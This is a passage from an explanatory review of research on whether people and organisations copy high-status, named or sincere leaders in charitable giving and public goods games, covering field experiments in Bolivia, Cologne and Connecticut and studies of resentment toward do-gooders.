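In *Reputation and Influence in Charitable Giving*, Reinstein and Riener (2010) tested whether followers respond differently when they know who the leader is. Students in Jena, Germany, each spent five minutes getting to know another student and later received €8, which they could keep or donate to a development charity. Some followers saw the donation of the person they had met, while others saw a donation from someone unnamed.

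Followers appeared to give more after a larger gift only if they knew who had made it. They gave an estimated 40 cents more for each extra euro from a named leader and 34 cents less for each extra euro from an unnamed one. Neither estimate differs clearly from zero, and the 74-cent gap between them, based on just 48 followers, is significant only at the 10% level. Named leaders also gave more, €2.79 on average, compared with €1.64 for unnamed leaders whose gifts followers would also see.

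Reinstein and Riener argue that a quality signal can't explain this pattern. Both kinds of gift came from students chosen at random, so followers should have learned as much about the charity from one kind as from the other. If anything, a named leader's gift is the worse signal, because the leader may have been trying to look generous. But their argument depends on the name adding no information, and after five minutes of conversation a follower may have had some idea of how sensible or sincere the leader was.

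The result fits association better, since it is hard to feel associated with someone unknown. But the named leaders were ordinary students with no special rank, so followers may have felt closer to someone they had met, or been embarrassed to give less. The stars in Pittsburgh were anonymous but had a visible rank. Followers apparently need to know something about the leader, but that could be either a name or a rank.

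### Prestigious and dominant leaders

Prestige and dominance can both bring influence. Henrich and colleagues cite a study of university sports teams in which rankings by prestige and by dominance were uncorrelated, and players sought advice from prestigious teammates on many subjects. According to *By Reverence, Not Fear*, experiments have also shown that both prestigious and dominant leaders emerge in groups of strangers.

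None of the leadership experiments in Pittsburgh, Valencia or Jena compared prestigious leaders with dominant ones. The second half of the Valencia experiment came closest. In it, low-status leaders punished followers and contributions rose, so a leader who relies on threats may do as well as a respected one while the game lasts. Under Henrich and colleagues' model, the difference would appear after the leader left, when followers who had acted out of fear would stop cooperating. An experiment could test this by removing the leader halfway through.

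Many real leaders are both dominant and prestigious, so it is hard to know why people copy them. In *Dominance in humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich note that one person can have both kinds of status, and that institutional power tends to bring out dominance. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe an experiment in which five-year-olds copied more pointless actions from their head teacher than from a researcher they knew or from a stranger. In another experiment, children were no more likely to copy such actions from an unfamiliar adult whom bystanders watched closely than from one whom bystanders ignored. The head teacher's authority, or the children's familiarity with her, may have mattered more than prestige.

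### Why rivals may respond differently

A rival may not want to be associated with the leader. In Kumru and Vesterlund's model, a rival who considers the leader an equal gains nothing from the association and so has no extra reason to copy. A rival who dislikes the association could do the opposite of what the leader does. Suppose each player can keep 1 or contribute it, and each contribution pays 1.5 to both players, so giving is worthwhile on its own. Suppose also that appearing beside the leader lowers the rival's payoff by *k*. After the leader has given, the rival gets 3 − *k* from giving and 2.5 from keeping, and so keeps if *k* is above 0.5. If the leader had kept the money, the same rival would have given, getting 1.5 instead of 1, so the leader's contribution deters a rival who was ready to give.

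A rival doesn't have to like the leader to act on a signal of quality, provided the project is worth as much to both of them. But the rival also has to trust the signal. Even in Potters and colleagues' friendly game, leaders often gave when the return was at its middle value of 0.75, and followers who copied them lost a quarter of what they put in. A competitor has more reason to suspect that the leader stands to gain from being copied.

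Rivals have their own reason to learn from a successful leader, because they want to adopt the practices that made the leader successful. If they can't tell which practices those are, they may copy generous ones too. Henrich and colleagues suggest that competition between would-be leaders might raise contributions, as each tries to attract followers, but their model doesn't include this competition. Where the leader's influence comes only from being watched, rivals who already watch the leader closely will copy the leader when matching benefits them and ignore the example when it doesn't.

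## Do real authorities and famous donors draw more imitation?

In field experiments, people raised more money when an elected village leader or a famous foundation led the giving than when an ordinary villager or an anonymous donor did. In the villages, most of the gain came from the leader's own gift, while naming the foundation led other people to give more in response to the same offer. But in workplace fundraising experiments, employees gave less after a superior's gift than after a coworker's.

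People with real authority also tend to have more money, education and knowledge than others. Field experiments can show whether such people are influential, but these differences make it harder to show why.

### Village presidents in Bolivia

Jack and Recalde (2015), in *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, studied 52 small rural communities in Bolivia, averaging 27 households each. Each community elects a president by majority vote at a public meeting. The job is unpaid, and presidents usually accept it because their neighbours picked them rather than because they sought it. Their status is therefore closer to prestige than to the power to coerce, although they also request municipal funds and organise collective work.

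The researchers invited one person from each of 12 households, including the president's, to a community meeting. Participants earned 35 bolivianos for answering a questionnaire and 10 for attending, a total of about $6.50, or a day's wage for farm work. They could then donate any amount towards environmental education books for the local school, at 10 bolivianos a book.

Each meeting split into two groups, most with five or six people. In some groups, everyone gave privately. In others, either a randomly chosen villager or the president announced a gift first, and the rest gave behind a cardboard screen, so nobody could punish a follower for giving little. Each community tried two of the three versions, which let the researchers compare groups from the same village.

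The experiment involved 580 people in 104 groups. Groups without a leader raised 42.9 bolivianos on average. Having the president go first increased the total by an estimated 9.36 bolivianos, almost the price of a book, while having a random villager go first lowered it by an estimated 0.64. The difference between the two kinds of leader is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The president's effect compared with no leader is less certain. Its standard error is 5.21, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20 bolivianos.

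The estimated gain also depends on the method. The 9.36 figure adjusts for differences between participants, and without that adjustment the estimate is 6.95. When Jack and Recalde analysed individual gifts instead of group totals, the increase was 1.03 bolivianos per person, or about 5.7 for an average group. Having the president lead therefore raised giving by between 13% and 22%.

### What the presidents gave and how villagers responded

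The raw averages, in bolivianos, show where the extra money came from.

| | No leader | Random villager leads | President leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's gift | – | 10.6 | 14.3 |
| Average gift from everyone else | 7.8 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Group total | 42.9 | 44.4 | 50.5 |

Followers of a president gave no more on average than people who had no leader. Groups led by a president raised 7.5 bolivianos more than groups without a leader, and the president's gift accounts for about 6.5 of that. Groups led by a president also raised 6 bolivianos more than groups led by a random villager, with 3.7 of the difference coming from the leader and 2.3 from the followers. These followers may have given more partly because they had seen a larger gift.

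Still, followers did react to what presidents gave. Small gifts discouraged people and large ones encouraged them, so the averages partly hide the reaction. The next table uses Jack and Recalde's estimates to show roughly how many followers gave at least 10 bolivianos. Without a leader, 38% of people gave that much.

| Leader's gift | After a random villager | After a president |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 bolivianos | 29% | 20% |
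| 10 bolivianos or more | 50% | 53% |

A large gift instead of a small one raised the share by 33 percentage points when it came from a president and by 22 points when it came from a random villager. The difference between these two responses could easily be chance (*p* = 0.53). Followers' gifts also barely changed with each extra boliviano from the president, so the simple slope shows no response. The researchers separated large gifts from small ones because the response did not seem to follow a straight line, and a test chosen to fit the data is weaker than one fixed in advance.

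The results for small gifts offer only a hint about why people copy high-status leaders. In Bolivia, unlike in Pittsburgh, followers' giving had room to fall after an ungenerous leader, and it fell further after a small gift from a president than after one from a random villager. This fits followers treating the gift as a signal of quality, or learning from people they respect, better than it fits their wanting to be associated with the leader. But the difference between 20% and 29% could again easily be due to chance.

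Presidents seem to have given more because they were leading. The eight presidents who gave privately gave about as much as their neighbours. After adjustment, presidents who led gave 5.85 bolivianos more than the average private giver, and randomly chosen leaders gave 1.69 more, though the difference between these two groups is uncertain (*p* = 0.14). Only leaders gave in public, so presidents may have wanted to set an example or just to look generous.

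### Office, personal characteristics or knowledge?

Presidents differed from other villagers in gender, education, wealth, meeting attendance, trust in non-governmental organisations and likelihood of being teachers. Jack and Recalde used these six characteristics to score how closely each leader resembled a typical president. They measured influence by how close followers' gifts came to the leader's, allowing for the size of the leader's gift.

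Randomly chosen villagers who resembled presidents were about as influential as presidents. Among leaders who didn't fit the typical president's profile, presidents had more influence than villagers. Holding office may therefore add little influence for someone who is already educated, wealthy and respected, and more for someone without those advantages. The evidence is thin because only 36 randomly chosen villagers led a group and the experiment didn't randomly assign wealth or education.

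Leaders also chose how much to give. A president's followers saw a larger gift from someone who was wealthier, more educated and in office, and the experiment can't cleanly separate these influences. To fix the amounts, the researchers would have had to deceive followers or tell them that the leader hadn't chosen freely. The strategy method, in which followers fill in a table with their response for each possible gift, would have avoided the problem but made the meeting less like an ordinary one.

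The experiment also tested whether a leader's gift works as a signal of quality. Before anyone gave, half the participants, always including the leader, could look through the books. If the gift is a signal, people who hadn't seen the books should rely more on the leader's judgement. They did respond more strongly to presidents, especially when the president gave little. But people who had seen the books also moved their gifts towards the president's, so signalling doesn't seem to explain all of the president's influence. With random leaders, the pattern didn't fit signalling at all.

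The test may understate how much signals matter. People who hadn't seen the books didn't know that the leader had seen them, and people who had seen them may still have thought the president was a better judge. Most of these comparisons are also imprecise.

Leaders' judgement can also influence decisions unrelated to charity. Jack and Recalde cite work by Miller and Mobarak in Bangladesh, where villagers became more likely to adopt a new technology when local opinion leaders unanimously accepted it, and less likely when the leaders unanimously rejected it.

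### A famous name on the same offer

In *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, Karlan and List (2020) avoided the problem of leaders choosing different amounts. They worked with TechnoServe, a charity that helps people in poor countries build businesses and farms. In December 2009, it sent letters to 61,466 Americans who had given to other charities but never to TechnoServe. Every letter said a large donor would add $2 for each $1 given. Half the letters named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the donor, and the other half said the donor was anonymous.

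| First three months | Gates Foundation named | Anonymous donor |
|---|---|---|
| People who gave | 1.06% | 0.84% |
| Money raised per letter | $0.44 | $0.31 |
| Average total per donor | $41.05 | $36.45 |

The first two differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.01), while the third could be (*p* = 0.15). The name had a large relative effect, raising 42% more money. In absolute terms, it brought in about $4,000 more and 68 more donors, or one extra donor for every 450 letters.

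Because the offer was the same in both letters, the difference must come from how people responded to the donor. But the comparison combines the effect of naming a donor with the effect of the donor being famous. In the Jena experiment, followers seemed to respond to gifts from ordinary students only if they knew who the giver was. A third letter naming a donor nobody had heard of would have separated the two effects.

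Karlan and List argue that the particular name mattered. TechnoServe had rented its mailing list from other charities, including two that worked on poverty with the foundation's support. Among people from those two charities, naming the foundation raised the share who gave by about 0.5 percentage points. Among everyone else, the increase was only 0.1 points, which is not clearly different from zero. If any name would have worked, the second group should have responded too.

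They also found that people who give to international poverty charities know more about the foundation. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, 43% of these donors said they could name causes it supports, compared with 28% of other respondents. This makes their argument plausible, but the two groups on the mailing list may have differed in other ways.

The anonymous offer might also have put people off. To check this, Karlan and List ran a second experiment with 51,971 past donors to TechnoServe. An offer of matching money from the Gates Foundation raised the share who gave to 0.86%, compared with 0.47% for a letter with no such offer. This comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the foundation's name and how much from the matching money.

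### Did the name vouch for the charity?

Karlan and List think the foundation's name worked mainly by signaling that the charity was good, because a large foundation has the resources to investigate a charity before supporting it. One piece of evidence is that the effect lasted. From the fourth month to the seventh year, 0.70% of people who had received the letter naming the foundation gave, compared with 0.53% of those who had received the other letter.

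Some of this may be due to further requests, however, because anyone who gave once joined TechnoServe's own mailing list. The second experiment is less open to this objection, since everyone in it kept receiving letters. There too, people who had received the Gates offer still gave more often in the following year. But Karlan and List also cite Meier's (2007) study of a university fundraising campaign, in which students gave more while a donor matched their gifts and less afterwards, leaving no overall gain.

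A more direct test measured what people thought of the charity. In 2020, almost 1,000 Americans read a description of TechnoServe. Some also read that the Gates Foundation was one of its largest donors, and others read that an anonymous donor was. Of those who read neither statement, 27% rated the charity "very good" or "excellent". Mentioning the foundation raised this by about 7 percentage points, while mentioning an anonymous donor made no difference. But on the full five-point scale, the foundation's name raised the average rating by only 0.02 points.

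Some respondents also read that the donor had researched TechnoServe before giving. If people value the foundation's judgement, this should have strengthened the effect of its name. Instead, the estimated increase in high ratings was 6 points with the statement and 9 without it. The difference is too small to mean much, but Karlan and List accept that the result weakens their case.

In December 2017, the charity-rating website Charity Navigator tested the effect of the Gates Foundation's name without any matching money. About a million visitors saw a menu link to a list of organisations fighting child malnutrition, and for half of them the link described the list as the Gates Foundation's picks. Those visitors gave 1.6 cents each on average, compared with 0.7 cents for the others (*p* = 0.05).

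The number of gifts hardly differed, with 41 when the name appeared and 38 when it didn't. The extra money came from larger gifts, which averaged $209 with the name and $98 without it. With so few gifts, a handful of generous people could have produced the gap. Fewer visitors clicked on the link when it mentioned the foundation (0.49%, compared with 0.63%), so the name didn't work by attracting attention to the list.

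Karlan and List do not rule out that the foundation's name made the letters more noticeable, or that some donors wanted to imitate one of the richest people in the world. They consider imitation less likely because the effect was concentrated among donors to poverty charities, and they would expect a celebrity to influence everyone. But people who know the foundation's work may also admire it more and enjoy supporting the same cause. The pattern is therefore consistent with donors wanting to be associated with the foundation, as well as with donors treating its support as a sign of the charity's quality.

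### A well-dressed donor on a tram

For *Follow the Leader or Follow Anyone*, Ebeling, Feldhaus and Fendrich (2012) followed a homeless man through Cologne's trams for two weeks as he asked for money. On some trams, a member of their team gave first, dressed to look either poor or rich. On others, the team did nothing.

The man was 65% more likely to receive a donation on a tram after a poor-looking donor gave than when the team did nothing. He was 22% more likely to receive one after a rich-looking donor than after a poor-looking one. For example, if passengers gave on 10% of trams without a first donor, they would give on 16.5% after a poor-looking donor and about 20% after a rich-looking one. Nearly two thirds of the total increase would then come from having any first donor.

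The later journal article, *A field experiment on the impact of a prior donor's social status* (Ebeling, Feldhaus and Fendrich, 2017), again reports that apparent high status strengthened the first donor's effect. Women tended to react to the donor's status more than men did.

This is a cleaner test of copying than the Bolivian experiment, because the rich-looking donors could not choose whether to lead or how to behave. It also suggests that status can matter even when it is a poor guide to knowledge, since a well-dressed passenger has no obvious way of knowing whether a stranger deserves help. Unlike the followers in Pittsburgh, passengers could also be seen joining in, so they may have enjoyed being associated with the donor more or felt more embarrassed not to join in.

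Signs of class can affect giving even when there is no example to copy. Callaghan, Delgadillo and Kraus (2022) ran an experiment in two large American cities in which a man appeared to be collecting money for the homeless. Pedestrians gave 2.55 times as much when he wore symbols of high social class as when he wore symbols of low class. Perhaps people trusted him more when he seemed to have higher status.

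### Respected villagers in Colombia

A first mover who meets the same people again also has to keep giving when others give less. d'Adda (2012) studied this in rural Colombia in *Leadership and influence*. Participants gave to a real conservation project, saw what a partner had given, and could then revise their own gift. They had first taken part in a ranking exercise that identified the community's formal and moral leaders.

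Pairs that included a leader gave more, and their giving fell less over time. Leaders gave more to begin with and were less likely to cut their gift after learning they had given more than their partner. These effects were stronger when the experiment drew attention to moral authority.

An earlier version of the work, *Social Status and Influence*, reports that leaders also valued the shared resource more. They may have given generously because they cared about conservation, and a community may choose such people as leaders. Leadership wasn't randomly assigned, so the experiment can't show that status itself made leaders generous or steady.

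Their steadiness matches that of the high-status leaders in Valencia, whereas the randomly chosen leaders in Erfurt tended to cut back. If patience helps, as the Erfurt estimates suggest, a respected leader could achieve more than others just by not giving up, even if followers copied all leaders equally closely.

### When the first giver is the boss

Managers often give first in workplace collections to set an example. *Workplace fundraising* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice in seven experiments. Employees gave less when they learned what a superior had given than when they learned what a coworker had.

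Jiang and colleagues estimate that the drop in giving was about 40% larger for a higher-level superior than for an employee's direct superior. A superior from another department reduced giving almost as much as the direct one, so resentment of one's own manager can't be the whole explanation.

Jiang and colleagues estimate that a feeling of disadvantage in position, pay and career prospects accounts for less than a fifth of the drop. The drop did not appear when people donated time instead of money, which suggests that differences in pay matter. If a manager and a coworker give the same sum, the manager gives up a smaller share of income, so an employee who tries to match the manager's share will give less.

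Yu and Kocher found a similar pattern in Munich, where members who gained little from a project responded weakly to leaders who gained a lot. In both cases, followers could reason that the leader could better afford to contribute. The village presidents in Bolivia were also wealthier than their neighbours, yet their followers gave no less than people without a leader. A difference in rank may discourage people more in a workplace, where everyone knows that higher rank brings higher pay.

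### Where field and laboratory results agree

The Pittsburgh and Bolivia experiments allow the closest comparison between laboratory and field, because both had leaders of different status who chose what to give. The table shows how much a leader's generous act raised a follower's chance of being generous, compared with an ungenerous act.

| | High-status leader | Other leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
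| Pittsburgh: star or no star | 39 points | 25 points | 14 points |
| Bolivia: president or random villager | 33 points | 22 points | 11 points |

The two figures are very similar, even though the settings were quite different. Neither difference is significant alone, and combining the two results with equal weight gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.15, so the similarity makes extra copying more plausible but does not establish it. The Cologne experiment and the TechnoServe letters add support from settings where leaders could not vary their own generosity, although the letters compared a famous donor with an unnamed one.

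High-status leaders also gave more than others in Pittsburgh, Bolivia and Colombia, though not in Valencia. In Pittsburgh and Bolivia, their larger contributions added more to the group's total than followers' closer copying did. A charity or village that wants a respected person to go first should therefore care at least as much about how much that person will give as about their status. In Bolivia, having a president who gave little seems to have been worse than having no leader.

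## Does a reputation for sincerity or moral purpose help a leader?

People are more willing to follow an example when they think the leader believes in it. The best evidence comes from a solar power campaign in which local organisers who had bought panels themselves recruited more households. A reputation for morality helps less reliably. People can resent those who seem to behave better than they do, and groups sometimes want to expel their most generous members. Few experiments test whether this resentment stops people from copying a leader.

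### Why costly acts are convincing

Anyone can praise a project, so praise is weak evidence of what the speaker thinks. Henrich's *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion* (2007) sets out a theory of how acts that involve personal loss, from animal sacrifice to martyrdom, affect what others learn from the people who perform them. In the 2009 version he called such acts credibility-enhancing displays. A person who believes what they say loses little by such an act, or even gains, but would lose a lot if they didn't believe it. In his standard example, someone who says a mushroom is safe may be lying or guessing, but if they eat it, they almost certainly believe what they said.

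Suppose residents think there is a 50% chance that a local organiser believes in solar panels. If believers and doubters would both praise the panels, hearing the organiser praise them leaves the estimate at 50%. Similarly, a company's mission statement, such as those AI developers publish, is no evidence of sincerity if the company would write it whether or not it believed it. But suppose 60% of believers would buy panels and only 10% of doubters would. By Bayes' rule, seeing the organiser buy panels should raise the residents' estimate to 86%, and seeing the organiser not buy them should lower it to 31%.

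Rewarding a leader for an action makes it weaker evidence that the leader believes in it. Suppose organisers got a bonus for buying panels, so that 90% of believers and 75% of doubters bought them. Seeing an organiser buy panels would then raise an observer's estimate that the organiser is a believer from 50% to only 55%.

### Solar panels in Connecticut

In *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*, Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues (2018) tested the theory on Solarize CT, a campaign that offered Connecticut households a group price on solar panels for a limited time. Each town had a volunteer "solar ambassador" who organised the local effort. The campaign recruited mainly elected officials, town managers and members of clean energy task forces, so most ambassadors already had some local standing. About a third of the ambassadors bought panels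 through the campaign themselves.

In a study of 58 towns by Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, ambassadors who bought solar panels recruited 62.8% more residents than those who didn't. In a near-final draft of the paper, the difference was 38% across 56 towns. The advantage appears in both versions, but its size is uncertain. The draft's main estimate is 19 extra households per town, with a plausible range of 4 to 34.

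Ambassadors chose whether to buy panels. An enthusiastic ambassador might both buy panels and recruit harder, and a good local installer might persuade both the ambassador and the neighbours. To separate the effect of the purchase from these influences, the researchers compared towns by whether the ambassador's roof was suitable for panels. Shade and roof shape probably have little to do with enthusiasm or the installer's quality, but a suitable roof raised an ambassador's chance of buying panels by about 60 percentage points. Towns whose ambassador had a suitable roof had about 16 more installations. Dividing 16 by 0.60 gives an estimate of 27 extra households installing panels because the ambassador bought them, with a range of 10 to 45.

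A sunny roof may also be a sign of a sunny town, but this is less of a worry because the simpler comparison held up when the researchers accounted for the number of suitable homes.

The roof comparison can't show why buying panels helped, though. An ambassador who has bought panels can answer questions about the process and show people the result. Residents who knew that an ambassador's roof was too shady also had no reason to doubt that ambassador's sincerity. Some of the 27 households may have responded to the ambassador's experience rather than to a display of belief.

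### What people think the organiser believes

Three online experiments examined belief more directly. In the first, 200 Americans read about the campaign and an ambassador who recommended it. They rated their own likelihood of buying panels at 5.06 on a seven-point scale if the ambassador had bought them and 3.97 if not. Participants' impressions of what the ambassador believed about the benefits statistically accounted for almost all of this difference.

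In the second experiment, 399 participants also read that they had overheard the ambassador's private opinion of solar panels. The table shows how likely, on average, they said they were to buy panels. Kraft-Todd and colleagues report two of the four averages, and the other two follow from their overall figures if the groups were equal in size.

| | Ambassador privately thinks solar is worthwhile | Ambassador privately thinks it isn't |
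|---|---|---|
| Ambassador bought panels | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Ambassador did not buy panels | 4.9 | 2.3 |

Once participants knew what the ambassador thought, the ambassador's purchase added only about 0.4 points on average, compared with 1.1 in the first experiment. An ambassador who recommended panels without buying them, but privately believed in them, was far more persuasive than one who bought panels without believing in them. Dislike of hypocrites therefore can't be the main reason people ignored ambassadors without panels.

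The third experiment, with 1,206 people, covered four less common practices: wearing a mask when ill, replacing a lawn with more sustainable ground cover, buying carbon offsets for flights and buying only used goods. Organisers who did these things themselves were again more persuasive, but the effect was 0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.75 in the first experiment.

All three experiments measured stated intentions rather than behavior. They also show the value of seeming to believe in a project, which differs from seeming to be a good person. Sincerity here works much like a signal of quality, because an ambassador's private opinion is evidence about whether panels are a good buy, so even a purely selfish listener should care about it.

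### Resentment of moral people

When someone behaves better than we do, we may feel inspired or judged. Monin (2007) reviews both reactions and suggests that people who feel judged may defend themselves by suspecting the other person's motives, treating the good deed as trivial or rejecting the person.

In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) studied this through meat-eaters' opinions of vegetarians. They first asked 47 meat-eating students to rate how moral meat-eaters and vegetarians were, from −3 to +3, and to guess how vegetarians would rate both groups.

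| | Vegetarians | Non-vegetarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat-eaters' own ratings | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Meat-eaters' guesses at vegetarians' ratings | 2.02 | −0.87 | 2.89 |

The students thought vegetarians were slightly more moral than other people, but expected vegetarians to think the gap was nine times as large. When asked for three words about vegetarians, 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The more superior they expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative their words were (a correlation of −0.52).

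A second study tested whether feeling judged causes the hostility. Half of 255 meat-eating students answered a few questions about how vegetarians would see their morality before rating vegetarians, and the other half gave their ratings first. Answering the questions first made the ratings 0.17 points more negative on a seven-point scale, a small effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

The students who had just criticised vegetarians were, if anything, slightly less attached to eating meat than the others (4.92 compared with 5.15 on a seven-point scale). Minson and Monin suggest that insulting vegetarians may have relieved the students' need to reject their message. They hadn't predicted this result and regard it as tentative. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who dislike a moral leader will refuse to follow.

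People may also respond better to a moral example if they see it before making their own choice. Minson and Monin describe an experiment by Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) in which the task was to pick a burglar from a line-up where the obvious suspect was the only Black man. Onlookers preferred someone who refused, calling the task offensive, to someone who went along with it. But participants who had already accused the Black suspect themselves disliked the person who refused. Followers in a leadership game see the leader's example before they choose, so it doesn't reflect badly on anything they have done. A person who campaigns against an established habit is more likely to provoke resentment.

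### Groups that reject generous members

Generosity can cause resentment even when it benefits everyone else. In Parks and Stone's *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group* (2010), students wanted to expel group members who gave a lot to a shared resource and took little, as well as those who exploited it.

WSU News, the news service of Washington State University, where Parks worked, describes the set-up. Psychology students believed they were playing in groups of five, but the researchers had invented the other four members. Each student could keep points or give them up for meal vouchers, and giving up points also improved the group's chance of winning money. Most of the invented members swapped one point for each voucher, but one was often either greedy, keeping every point and taking many vouchers, or unselfish, giving up many points for few vouchers.

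Most students didn't want to work with the greedy member again, and a majority didn't want to work with the unselfish one either. Those who rejected the unselfish member often said this person made them look bad or was breaking the rules. A few suspected ulterior motives. Such suspicions may often be wrong, since Fernández-Duque and Hiscox found that first movers who gave extra to charity did so mainly out of altruism.

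Two follow-up studies ruled out the possibility that students simply found the unselfish member confused or unpredictable. In a fourth study, some students wanted the member out of the group because they objected to the standard the member was setting, and others because they saw the member as a rule-breaker.

The complaint that an unselfish member breaks the rules may apply less to a leader. In these groups, the other members had shown what a normal swap looked like, and the unselfish member departed from it. A leader who moves first acts before any such norm exists. The complaint that an unselfish member makes others look bad applies fully to leaders, because a high first contribution makes a follower who keeps everything look worse.

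Other researchers have found that groups prefer members who exceed a norm to members who fall short of it. Kim (2019) argues in *Different Reactions to Deviant Group Members in the Public Goods Dilemma* that the group's task could explain the conflicting findings. Unselfish members are therefore not always unpopular, and a group that wants to expel them may still copy them.

### Punishing people who give more

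In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found that some people will pay to harm a generous group member. They ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds. In each round, every member received 20 tokens and all four chose at the same time how many to contribute. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every member. In one version, members could then punish each other anonymously, and each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target.

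Antisocial punishment means punishing someone who gave at least as much as the punisher did. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne. In some other cities, including Muscat and Athens, people punished those who gave more than they did about as harshly as those who gave less. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its groups contributed (a rank correlation of −0.90). In Boston, average contributions were 9.3 tokens without punishment and 18 with it, while in Athens they were 6.4 without it and 5.7 with it.

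Generosity was less dangerous than these results suggest. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, reanalysed the same data by how much the target gave, rather than by whether the target gave more than the punisher. Larger contributions did not attract more punishment in any city. Each extra token contributed generally reduced the punishment a person received by 0.05 to 0.10 of a token, so someone who gave 15 tokens could expect 0.5 to 1 token less than someone who gave 5. Riyadh and Muscat were the only cities with no significant relationship.

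Both findings can be true, because some low contributors punish generous people, but they and everyone else punish free-riders more. In most of these cities, a leader who worried about punishment would still have been safer giving a lot.

Herrmann and colleagues list resentment of goodness, or "do-gooder derogation", as a possible motive for antisocial punishment, but they consider revenge more likely in most cities. People who had been punished in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next, and the effect was clear in seven of the 16 cities. They may have guessed that the generous members had punished them. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare-dodging.

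### When followers know what the leader gains

Few experiments tell followers why a leader gave. The nearest substitutes vary what the leader earns and let followers draw their own conclusions.

Schuhmacher, Towry and Zureich (2022), in *Leading by Example in Socially Driven Organizations*, ran two experiments on organisations with a social mission. When followers couldn't see the leader's pay contract, they gave more if the leader gave more. When they could see it, a higher fixed salary or stronger performance pay weakened the effect of the leader's example. Performance pay can make a contribution look self-interested. A fixed salary gives the leader no extra reason to contribute, but followers may have thought that a well-paid leader could easily afford to give, as employees seem to think about their superiors in workplace collections.

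Paying leaders a moderate amount can still raise contributions. Cappelen, Reme and colleagues (2014), in *Leadership and incentives*, let participants volunteer to contribute first for no pay, moderate pay or high pay. Average contributions with a moderately paid leader were 63% higher than with an unpaid leader and more than 90% higher than with no leader, so unpaid leadership raised contributions by at least about 17%.

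High pay did worse than moderate pay because it attracted leaders who cared less about doing the right thing and made it harder to lead by example. The researchers also found the second effect in a survey of the general population. Their experiment suggests that followers react to what a leader gains, but that the reaction matters little when the gain is modest. Moderate pay may also have helped by persuading more people to lead, which was the main obstacle in Lyon.

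Followers in any public goods game know that the leader profits when they contribute, and many copy the leader anyway. But the low-stake followers in Munich responded weakly to high-stake leaders. They may have objected to the leader's motive, or they may have objected to the unequal benefits.

Volunteering to lead also reveals something about a leader's motive. Rivas and Sutter (2008) found that groups with voluntary leaders did much better than groups with leaders imposed by the experimenters. But volunteers also tend to give more, and the experiments described earlier had mixed results on whether followers respond more favorably to them.

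A cleaner test would use the strategy method, in which followers state how much they would contribute for each possible contribution by the leader. They would do this once for a leader who earns a bonus whenever followers contribute and once for a leader who earns no bonus. Any difference between the two sets of answers would show how much the leader's gain affects imitation.

### When purpose seems to help

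A moral purpose seems most useful when followers can see the leader give something up for it. The solar experiments support this, but a sacrifice isn't always necessary. *Announcements of Support and Public Good Provision* (Kessler, 2017) reports a field experiment on workplace fundraising in which people were given an easy way to announce their support for a charity without committing to donate. This raised donations by $865 per campaign, or 16% of average giving. A statement of support may be enough when people already think a cause is worthwhile and want to know whether others support it. Solar panels were rare and expensive, so residents had more reason to look for proof that the ambassador believed in the panels.

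Leaders are also more effective when they have little to gain from being followed. The evidence for this comes from leaders' pay. Moderately paid leaders still succeed, which suggests that a leader's purpose doesn't have to be free of self-interest. A large, visible gain is riskier because followers can then plausibly attribute the leader's generosity to self-interest.

The third condition is that the leader's example shouldn't imply a reproach to everyone else. This is difficult because people imagine more reproach than there is. In Minson and Monin's survey, meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate meat-eaters' morality at −1.14, but vegetarians actually rated it at −0.33. Judge, Fernando and Tan (2019), in *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities*, found that people expected more reproach from a vegan who spoke of moral duty than from one who spoke of consequences, and thought less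 of the vegan who spoke of duty. A leader may therefore do better to explain what a contribution will achieve than to present it as an obligation, although the experiment measured opinions of a vegan and not whether anyone followed the example.

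## Do companies copy prestigious companies?

Companies seem to learn from prestigious ones when they want to improve their own business. It is much less clear that they will follow a prestigious company in accepting a cost for the public's benefit. Large, well-known firms were especially likely to join the US chemical industry's safety and environmental programme, but members did not cut their pollution faster than other firms.

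The experiments described so far are a limited guide to how companies behave, because most involved individuals who weren't competing with each other. A company that copies an expensive safety measure has to pay for it and may also lose customers to rivals that don't copy it.

### Why one company might copy another

In 1983, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field become alike. Governments and other powerful bodies push them in the same direction, their professional staff share the same norms, and managers who are unsure what to do copy other organisations. Only the last is imitation. Barnett, Xiao and Zhou (2021) explain in *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism* that, in this theory, companies copy others to be seen as legitimate. A practice can therefore spread whether or not it works.

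*Interorganizational imitation and payment mode decisions in cross‐border acquisitions* draws on a distinction by Lieberman and Asaba (2006). A company may copy another because it thinks the other knows more, or because it doesn't want to fall behind a rival. If it wants to learn, it should prefer firms that seem well informed, and prestige may be a sign of that, but if it wants to keep pace, it should watch its closest competitor, even if that competitor has little prestige.

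Neither motive gives a company much reason to copy a practice that only adds costs. Suppose two firms each make £10 of profit on £100 of sales, and a new safety system would cost each of them £2. If the leading firm installs it, the other can keep its £2 or use it to cut prices. The second firm has a reason to install the system only if it also saves money, perhaps by preventing accidents, or if customers, insurers or regulators begin to expect it.

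### Popular, successful and effective choices

*Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (Haunschild and Miner, 1997) distinguished three kinds of copying among companies choosing an investment bank to advise them on buying another company. Each kind could lead a company to a different bank.

| Kind of copying | What the company copies | Bank it would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | What many others do | The one most other buyers have used |
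| Trait | What companies with certain features do, such as large or successful ones | The one those companies have used |
| Outcome | What seems to have worked | The one whose clients got good deals |

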